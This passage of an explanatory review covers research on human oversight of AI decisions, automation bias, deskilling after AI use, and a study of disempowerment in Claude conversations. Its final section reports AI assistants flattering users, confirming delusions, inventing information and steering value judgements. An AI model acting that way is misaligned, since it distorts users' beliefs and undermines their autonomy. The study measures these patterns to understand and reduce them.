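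People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached about 78% accuracy. The actual rules couldn't identify those questions because the model's confidence was about the same when it was wrong as when it was right.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, which is less than one question better than the model's own 37.7% on a test of 122. People gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions, and seeing the model's answers didn't significantly help them when it was wrong.

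People have something to add, though these methods seldom capture it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of human raters were right on 62.5% of the items and a model on 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Two AI models were more likely to make the same mistakes as each other than the same mistakes as people, so a human opinion was more informative than a second model's. Always picking the right answer when either the raters or the model had it would have given an accuracy of 77% or 78%. Giving people the AI's help changed their accuracy by only a few percentage points, and sometimes lowered it.

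Combining human and AI judgements can make use of these differences. The study behind the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because their different errors tended to cancel out. Doctors in such groups improve the diagnosis without having the final say, whereas the doctors with GPT-4 had the final say but would have scored higher by submitting its answers unchanged.

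### Following wrong advice

A person who reviews an AI's answers can go wrong by following bad advice, which is called over-reliance, or by rejecting good advice. Researchers in aviation first described automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer to the others. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% of the puzzles where it was set to be right and 31.5% of those where it was set to be wrong.

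Participants consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Having the chatbot also raised their confidence in their answers by 11.7 percentage points, even though it was wrong about half the time.

Some participants would have given the chatbot's wrong answers anyway, because they were the ones people tend to think of themselves. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore a better measure of the harm than how many people followed the wrong answers. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

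In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who received mostly wrong AI advice answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. This suggests they could have used their own judgement all along but had too little reason to.

Wrong AI advice can mislead professionals too. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from about 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had first built up trust with ten correct suggestions and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems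 in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often wrong advice misleads radiologists in hospitals.

A general course on AI may not be enough protection against its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate an AI's output critically. Doctors who could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial included no untrained doctors, who might have done worse.

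Some of this is ordinary deference to advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. People also wrongly reject AI advice. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people disagreed more with an AI when it judged a statement to be a lie than when it judged one to be true, and their disagreement tended to grow as the AI expressed more confidence.

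### Making people think first

If people accept advice because checking it takes effort, an interface could make them think before they see it. Designers call such features cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

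In the ordinary designs, people immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation of it. In the forcing designs, they had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table combines the results for each kind of design. Participants gave the ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
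| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Would like to use it frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

When people were forced to think, their success rate on meals where the AI was wrong more than tripled, although they still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Their overall accuracy didn't improve. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that people found the right ingredient on roughly 67% of the other meals with the forcing designs and 72% with immediate advice. This suggests that the forcing designs also led people to use good advice less, though a difference this small could be due to chance. Under every design, people would have done better by always accepting the AI's choice of ingredient.

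People found the forcing designs significantly more complex. On average, they also liked and trusted the designs a little less, but these differences were not significant. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most from the designs when the AI was wrong, yet they liked and trusted them significantly less than immediate advice. A company that competes for users may therefore have little reason to adopt such designs, even for the people they help most.

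Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly on people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload users and lower their performance.

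Making advice easier to check may work better than making people wait for it. *AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. Sánchez suggests this may explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with difficult diagnoses. A radiologist can look at the spot an AI has marked, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

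Knowledge of the subject may also help. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, those with more training in radiology were far less prone to automation bias. The study was small and used written cases, but its result is consistent with the smaller fall in accuracy among experienced mammogram readers.

### When review lowers accuracy

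A simple calculation shows why a reviewer can improve one AI's decisions and make another's worse. Suppose an AI is right with probability a. A person reviews every decision, corrects a share c of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides a share f of its correct answers. Then

Joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

For example, a reviewer might correct 60% of the AI's errors (c = 0.6) and override 5% of its correct answers (f = 0.05). The table shows the results of 100 decisions as the AI improves and these two rates stay the same.

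| AI's accuracy alone | Errors corrected | Correct answers overridden | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 4 | 88% |
| 90% | 6 | 4.5 | 91.5% |
| 95% | 3 | 4.75 | 93.25% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 4.95 | 94.65% |

The reviewer adds eight percentage points to the weakest AI and takes more than four from the strongest. She hasn't become any less careful, but a better AI gives her fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. Review raises accuracy only if

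a < c / (c + f)

For this reviewer, the limit is about 92%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she would have to correct more than 95% of its errors to be useful, unless she also overrode fewer of its correct answers.

The bird experiment shows how good reviewers can be. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never overrode a correct answer. Shaw and Nave's participants were much worse reviewers. When they consulted the chatbot, they overrode 7.3% of its right answers and 20.2% of its wrong ones. Even if every override of a wrong answer produced the right one, people who overrode at these rates would lower the accuracy of any AI that was right more than about 73% of the time. The puzzles were designed to mislead, so these rates aren't an estimate for ordinary work.

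In practice c and f would probably change as the AI improved. The remaining errors might be harder to spot, and a reviewer who rarely saw one might stop looking. She might also lose the skill to notice them, a possibility researchers have studied in colonoscopy. Each of these changes would lower c. But she might also learn to override only when she had strong evidence. If f fell to 1% and c stayed at 60%, review would help until the AI was right more than 98% of the time.

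The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. With the AI that is right 95% of the time, the reviewer in the example corrects 3 errors for every 4.75 she introduces. Her work is still worthwhile if the errors she corrects are, on average, at least 1.6 times as harmful as the ones she introduces. For example, a hospital might accept several unnecessary follow-up tests to catch one more cancer.

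### A reason to remove the person

If an institution cares about accuracy and knows that human review lowers it, greater AI capability gives it a reason to let the AI decide alone. This can reduce human agency, but it doesn't have to, because institutions can still choose to give people a say. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that where AI already outperforms people and its decisions can be checked against a right answer, people's contribution has repeatedly been negative unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration.

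Human review also costs money, so an institution may want to drop it even if it does no harm. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women in which AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%. The number of cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, and clinicians still made the final decisions. In another trial, with 900 diabetic patients, an AI screened for eye disease without a specialist checking its results at the time. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease.

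In a small preliminary study, *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, most of the doctors interviewed didn't fear losing their clinical autonomy, but they mentioned cost pressure and automation bias as risks to it.

Like the ambulance handler, an eye specialist who no longer checks the results loses some control over her work, but her patient may be diagnosed sooner and keep his sight. She loses less control if she was already approving nearly all the results.

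The accuracy argument doesn't always require removing people from a decision altogether. An institution could have people handle the parts they do better, pool their judgements with the AI's, or review only doubtful cases. The last option depends on the AI identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong, which GPT-5-mini did not do in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

### Missing information and personal values

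The case for removing the person is weaker when she knows something relevant that the AI doesn't. An AI might recommend the best drug for a patient's condition without knowing that he lives alone and can't safely inject himself. A nurse who has talked to him would be right to override it. Such overrides raise c, but a test that gives the person and the AI the same written case leaves out the knowledge that makes them useful. *ComplLLM* (2026) discusses methods for using such knowledge.

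This reason for giving the person the final say may not last. If the nurse can put what she knows into the patient's record, a later version of the AI can use it. She would still contribute to the decision but would no longer need the final say. Her authority is more secure where the relevant facts are hard to record, or where the patient will tell them only to someone he trusts.

Institutions may also be wrong about how accurate their AI is. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a commercial system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that a later study of more than 38,000 hospital stays found that the system missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A hospital that had stopped giving its doctors a say in these decisions because it believed the system was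 accurate would have made a serious mistake.

But the doctors who used it hadn't discovered how bad it was either, because each saw only a few alerts at a time. Having people review individual cases is therefore a poor substitute for testing the system on the hospital's own patients. An institution needs those test results before it can use the formula to justify removing anyone.

The accuracy argument is weakest when the right decision depends on the affected person's values. Suppose a man with a slow-growing cancer can choose between surgery, which lowers his risk of dying but may leave him incontinent, and regular monitoring. An AI may predict the outcomes of both better than any doctor, and there may be good reason to stop a doctor from overriding its predictions. But those predictions don't determine how much risk of dying the man should accept to avoid incontinence.

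This is a reason to give the final say to the patient rather than the doctor. A doctor who overrides the AI because she would want surgery herself does nothing for the patient's autonomy. If she asks what he cares about and explains the options, she may help him choose well, though an AI might also be able to do this.

An AI might also learn to predict which option such patients choose. Suppose it was right 95% of the time and recommended surgery, but the man chose monitoring. By the formula's standard, he would have overridden an AI that was more accurate than most reviewers. But the AI was predicting his choice, so if he understands the options and still wants monitoring after thinking it over, the prediction was wrong. If autonomy includes making one's own important decisions, as Formosa thinks, the man would have reason to keep the choice even if the prediction was certain to be right.

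## Skills in working life before and after AI

A person who reviews an AI's decisions may lose the ability to spot its errors if the AI does most of the checking. The randomised trials mostly tested learners, so researchers have compared professionals' unaided work before and after their workplaces introduced AI to find out whether people lose a skill they have practised for decades.

The best-studied professionals are doctors who perform colonoscopies. They guide a camera through the bowel and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates tend to be better protected against cancer. In the past few years, hospitals have bought AI systems that analyze the video and mark suspicious spots.

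### Nineteen doctors in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy, at the end of 2021, with the three months after. The centres were in a trial that automatically switched the AI on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some of their work without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

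Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes them more likely, but adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved.

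On days with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, more than on days without it but no more than before they had any AI. In randomised trials of these systems, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the trials overstated how much AI adds if the doctors in them had grown less careful whenever it was off.

The figure for AI days also fits a less alarming explanation, that something else lowered detection in early 2022 on days with and without AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI, suggests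 that tired or hurried doctors may have found fewer adenomas. However, the count appears to leave out the screening examinations that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may not have risen much. The new patients may also have differed from the earlier ones in ways the study couldn't adjust for. The reason for the examination was missing from the records of more than a third of all patients.

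Chance may also explain part of the fall. The centre with the highest rate before AI, 39.7%, dropped 12 points, while the two that started at about 22% dropped much less. Most of the overall fall came from the five female doctors, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be random. Nobody has explained why AI should affect women more than men. If the five women had had an unusually good autumn before AI, their rate would have fallen back with or without it, an effect called regression to the mean.

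Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost a skill. Osmani raises this possibility, doubting that people with so much experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people used to support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when an AI was looking for polyps. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's mark may search less carefully when working without the AI, even though she could still find the adenoma if she tried.

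In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. A doctor might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong, for example by scheduling regular work with the AI off and recording results with and without it separately.

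If the doctors had reallocated their attention, something else should have improved, but the study found no such improvement. The doctors did still find about 6 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 examinations in both periods. They may therefore have missed mainly less dangerous growths, though advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to confirm that.

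### Thirteen doctors in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind, including adenomas) that they judged to be 5 millimetres or larger.

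| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, and this gain remained significant after adjustment for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last, and the final figure of 36.3% makes it look as if some of it did.

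That appearance is misleading, because the doctors did very different numbers of examinations in the last phase. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25, and all three had found fewer polyps than the group's average from the start. If each doctor had kept her rate from before the AI, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%, because the better detectors did a larger share of the examinations. In the study's statistical model, which allows for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI were 1.03 times the odds before it, practically no change.

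However, this figure isn't adjusted for changes in the patients. In the last phase, the inexperienced doctors' patients were older (median age 61 instead of 56) and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15% instead of 26%). Both changes make a doctor more likely to find a polyp, so they could be hiding a small loss of skill.

For the experienced doctors, the odds after the AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. In Poland the figure was about 0.7. The Norwegian data therefore count against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but they are compatible with a smaller loss, such as a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the six experienced doctors found more polyps after the AI than before it, and three found fewer.

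### Why the two studies might differ

Yuichi Mori, a physician and researcher in Oslo, worked on both studies, which differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| Duration | 6 months | About 3½ years |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma of any size, or a cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm, by the doctor's estimate |
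| The AI at the time of the later test | Still in use on other days | Removed |
| Patients with inflammatory bowel disease | Excluded | Included |

Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors still had the AI on other days. They suggest that any harm may disappear once people stop using the tool. This fits a change in the doctors' habits rather than a loss of ability. A doctor who will have the AI back tomorrow may still half expect its help, while one who has lost it for good has to search for herself. The Norwegian doctors might also have done badly for their first few weeks without AI and then recovered, which an average over the whole phase would hide.

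A Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues makes this explanation less convincing. It followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without, and matched the patients in the two groups (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). As in Poland, the AI stayed in use. But doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve when working without it, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that the research team included the system's developers. Doctors may also have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

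The different measures may account for more of the disagreement. AI mainly helps doctors find small growths. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, with most of the gain in adenomas under 10 millimetres. If doctors come to rely on AI for the growths it is best at finding, they should miss mostly small ones when it is off. The Norwegian study ignored anything under 5 millimetres, so it would have overlooked part of such a loss. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland also fits this explanation. The Norwegian measure also depends on the doctor's estimate of each polyp's size, so a doctor who overestimates will appear to find more polyps that meet the 5-millimetre cutoff.

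The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have depended little on the AI. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been reluctant to use it. If they kept looking for polyps themselves, they were unlikely to lose the skill. The inexperienced doctors did benefit from the AI, but they were still learning. Their last-phase examinations took place, on average, almost a year and a half after their first-phase ones, and ordinary progress over that time could have made up for some loss of skill.

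### What a before-and-after comparison can establish

These studies have an advantage over the short experiments on learning because they observe professionals using an important skill with real patients in their ordinary jobs. A large enough study of this kind can establish that performance changed and by how much.

A before-and-after comparison can't show on its own that AI caused the change. In Poland, the AI arrived within weeks of the end of the screening programme, and the data can't fully separate the two. A comparison group of similar centres without AI would have helped. If those centres had seen the same fall in early 2022, the AI could hardly be responsible. If their rates had held steady, the evidence that AI caused the fall would be much stronger. The Polish trial randomised only which days had AI. It can therefore compare AI days with other days after the system arrived, but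 it has no randomised comparison with doctors who had never used the system.

A result of no change is also hard to interpret, because lost skill and ordinary learning can cancel out. Detection rates also do not show whether a doctor has lost the ability to find adenomas or has stopped looking as hard. The difference matters because a reminder might restore her effort, but she would need retraining to regain a lost ability.

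Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which some doctors would start with AI and others without it, then swap. If each group's unaided detection fell after it got the AI and recovered after the AI was removed, there would be few explanations other than the AI. In their reply to letters about their study, they describe it as hypothesis-generating, not definitive. Mori told Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that more studies are needed to confirm the effect, but that people who use AI should know they risk losing some of their skills.

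### Doctors who learned with AI

All the Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they had AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that new doctors who trained with AI still acquired the skill, unlike the programmers who let a chatbot write their code. The study used the records of six new doctors at one Polish centre, three of whom had trained with AI and three without. After training, which required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, the researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor performed, all without AI.

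The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of their patients, compared with 30.3% for the other doctors. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flat and easy to miss. The difference for advanced adenomas was small and not significant.

The AI came from the same company and product line as the one in the study of experienced doctors, so the device alone can't explain why one group did worse without it and the other did better. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that having to check each of the AI's false alarms taught the trainees to inspect the bowel thoroughly. The AI-trained doctors seemed to spend about a minute longer on the inspection, although this figure was missing for 38% of examinations. The AI may give experienced doctors a reason to relax the search habits they already have, while its frequent prompts to look again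 may help trainees form theirs.

But the evidence for this is thin. The study included 6,000 patients and reports its result as very precise, but it compared only three doctors with three others. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. With differences that large, one group of three could easily have a detection rate five points higher than another for reasons unrelated to AI. The doctors were not randomly assigned, they had different mentors, and the study has no record of how well they detected adenomas during training. The Norwegian study, which measured seven inexperienced doctors before and after, found no such lasting gain.

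### When the assistant stops working

The strongest evidence that workers can keep what they gain from AI comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 agents who answered customers' questions by text chat. An AI assistant read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use, change or ignore. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most.

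Sometimes the AI assistant broke down, and the agents had to work without it. Yao (2026) notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that most studies of AI and productivity measure only what people do while they have the tool, but these outages make the call-centre study an exception. During the outages, agents who had used the AI still handled chats faster than they had before getting it. If they had only been passing on its suggestions, they should have fallen back to their old speed.

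An outage is a good test because nobody plans it, so the agents couldn't prepare and the researchers didn't choose who would be affected. The comparison with the time before the AI is less reliable, since new agents get faster with practice anyway. But the company introduced the assistant gradually, so agents who were still waiting for it show roughly how much practice alone adds. Speed is also only part of the job, since an agent can finish a chat quickly without solving the customer's problem. And an outage is short, so it can't show how long the gain would last if the company withdrew the assistant for good.

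The agents' work may have made learning easier than it was for the programmers or the Polish doctors. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the company's best agents, so each suggestion showed how a good colleague might reply. An agent had to read it and decide whether to send it, and soon saw how the customer responded. The same kinds of problem also kept coming up. By contrast, a mark on a screen shows a doctor where an adenoma is but not how she could have found it herself.

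Over a longer period, people may still forget how to do the work a tool does for them. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated accounting software, without AI, for more than a decade. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The call-centre agents had their assistant for months, and it suggested what to do instead of doing the work out of their sight. Either difference could explain why the agents learned and the accountants forgot.

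The same tool can also help some people in a profession and not others. Yao cites a three-month experiment in which patent lawyers drafted better documents with AI. In a later task without AI, the senior lawyers who had used it did better than a control group. The junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or badly. The researchers suspect that some juniors had learned faster with the AI while others had relied on it instead of thinking for themselves.

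### Go players and superhuman programs

Professional Go players can't consult a program during a game, so their moves show how well they play unaided. Records of their games go back long before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used a modern Go program to compare the estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen.

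Lee Sedol retired after superhuman Go programs appeared, but players in general began to make significantly better moves. They also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these novel moves became more strongly associated with good play.

They might have done so by memorising the programs' moves. Even a move that no human had played before could have been copied from a program. Memorising works best in the opening, when the same positions recur from game to game. Later, almost every position is new, and a player has to work out what to do. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied about 750,000 professional moves from around the time that players first got access to a superhuman program. Players made fewer and smaller errors, and they improved most in the early part of the game.

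That pattern suggests that memorised openings account for much of the improvement, though not necessarily all of it. Players are also most uncertain in the opening, so they have the most to learn there about judging a position. A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving players positions that no program had shown them and testing whether those who trained with AI choose better moves. Even a player who has only memorised moves has gained something, since she can use that knowledge in a game. But she may not know how to respond when her opponent plays an unexpected reply, because she knows which move is good without knowing why.

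The Go evidence is a before-and-after comparison, so it shares some of the weaknesses of the colonoscopy studies. Players also gained access to online games and larger databases during those years, and the strongest players may have come from a better-trained generation. But Choi and colleagues found larger gains among younger players and in countries with more exposure to AI, as one would expect if players were learning from the programs.

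Chess players had strong computers to practise with much earlier. Yao cites a study in which training with them raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mainly among weaker players, while those at world-championship level did not improve. Yao notes that a chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to find her own moves. An AI that writes code can do the work that a programmer would otherwise have practised on.

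### Elite programmers

Yao's own study looks for both kinds of practice among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on set problems and compete in rated contests. Nothing effectively stops them from using AI there. Some also get through qualifying rounds to reach the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams of three, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils. These finals take place in person, under supervision and without AI.

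The website doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practised between 2018 and 2025. The signs of AI use were solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick corrections after a failure. Someone who submits an AI's code will often succeed at once but may be unable to repair the code quickly when it fails.

Users who entered their first rated contest after mid-2021, when GitHub released its coding assistant Copilot, shifted towards this pattern more than those who had started before 2019. But the shift didn't begin abruptly when ChatGPT came out, and it was larger on hard problems, where AI was then weakest, than on easy ones. At least part of it may therefore be unrelated to AI, which makes everything that follows less certain.

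Among ordinary users, those who showed the AI-like pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved less. Each standard deviation in the pattern went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of 300. Yao found no significant relation among users who had reached one of the two finals. Among collegiate finalists who had started after mid-2021, those who had moved further towards the pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems, about 0.16 more for each standard deviation, compared with an average of 4.8.

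Yao explains these results by selection. Some people use AI for explanations and hints but do the hard work themselves, while others let it do the practice for them. Both groups can look equally good on the website, but the second will tend to fail the qualifying rounds. Ordinary users include both groups, so the harm to the second lowers the average. Finalists belong mostly to the first group, who may learn more with more AI. On this account, the finalists' success is no reason to expect AI to help everyone in the same way.

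The explanation fits the junior lawyers, whose results also spread out, but the data support it only weakly. The result for the recent finalists rests on 67 people, each given their whole team's score, and it is not statistically significant under some reasonable methods of analysis. The contrast between finalists and ordinary users also depends on whom the study counts as active. Under the loosest definition, finalists who showed the pattern improved less, as ordinary users did. Finalists often have coaches, teammates and carefully chosen problems, which could protect them whatever they do with AI. Ratings measure a person's standing relative to others, so a slower rise means that people learned less than their rivals, not that they lost skills they already had.

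If Yao is right, employers and teachers can't tell from someone's AI-assisted work whether she has the skill herself, but a supervised test without AI would show them. Yao's data can't show whether such tests also change how people practise. Tests may only identify people who have let AI do the practice, when it is too late to help them. Or people may practise properly because they know a test is coming, so announcing one would protect their skills. The American undergraduates who learned more with AI knew they would be tested, but no one has run the experiment with a second group that didn't know.

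## What conversation records and surveys show

Companies that run AI assistants hold records of millions of conversations in which people used AI for their own purposes rather than a researcher's. These records cover far more people than any trial and include subjects that trials rarely touch, such as whether to leave a partner. The largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the AI assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

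### Beliefs, judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues looked for situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might lead her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs above the wildlife she cares about. Or she might be short of time and have it write a public comment that misstates her position.

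The second and third parts are versions of the authenticity condition in theories of autonomy. The first covers people who are true to their values but act on false beliefs. All three concern how a person copes within her situation, however bad it is, so the measure doesn't account for how many options she has. For example, Raz's man trapped in a pit would not count as disempowered if he knew where he was and scratched his ear when he chose to.

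Losing a skill doesn't count as situational disempowerment either, unless the person needed that skill to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to her or to act on it. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS still knows where she is and can go where she wants. But many skills may fall under the exception. A doctor who can no longer spot an AI's mistakes, for example, has lost a skill she needs to form accurate beliefs about her patient. Even so, the rate of situational disempowerment could be low while a great deal of deskilling took place, and the study did not try to measure deskilling.

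### Rating conversations without reading them

To protect users' privacy, AI models rather than Anthropic's staff read the conversations. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each part of the definition and described the behaviour it found. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, with paraphrased quotations.

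The researchers compared the larger model's ratings with human ratings on a test set, and more than 95% were within one level of each other. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A mild rating from a person and a moderate rating from the model count as agreement, even though most of the study's figures include moderate cases and leave out mild ones. The model also made some plain mistakes, such as flagging some people who had ordered the AI to call them "Master" as people who treated the AI as their master.

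The ratings measure the potential for disempowerment because a transcript seldom contains enough information to establish actual harm. It may show that a woman asked whether her boyfriend was manipulative and that the AI said yes, but not what he is like, what she wants from a relationship or whether she left him. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about their own health. The potential for disempowerment is always there, but whether it causes harm depends on how the doctor uses that position.

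| Part of the definition | What counts as severe potential | Most common pattern | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | Flattering agreement with what the user already believes | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | Verdicts on the character of people the user knows | None found |
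| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Complete scripts for personal messages | 0.018% |

Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed a user in a severely vulnerable state, such as an acute crisis. The potential for disempowerment and signs of actual harm were more common among vulnerable users and among those who were emotionally attached to the AI, depended on it or treated it as an authority.

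Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and the same share of those on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

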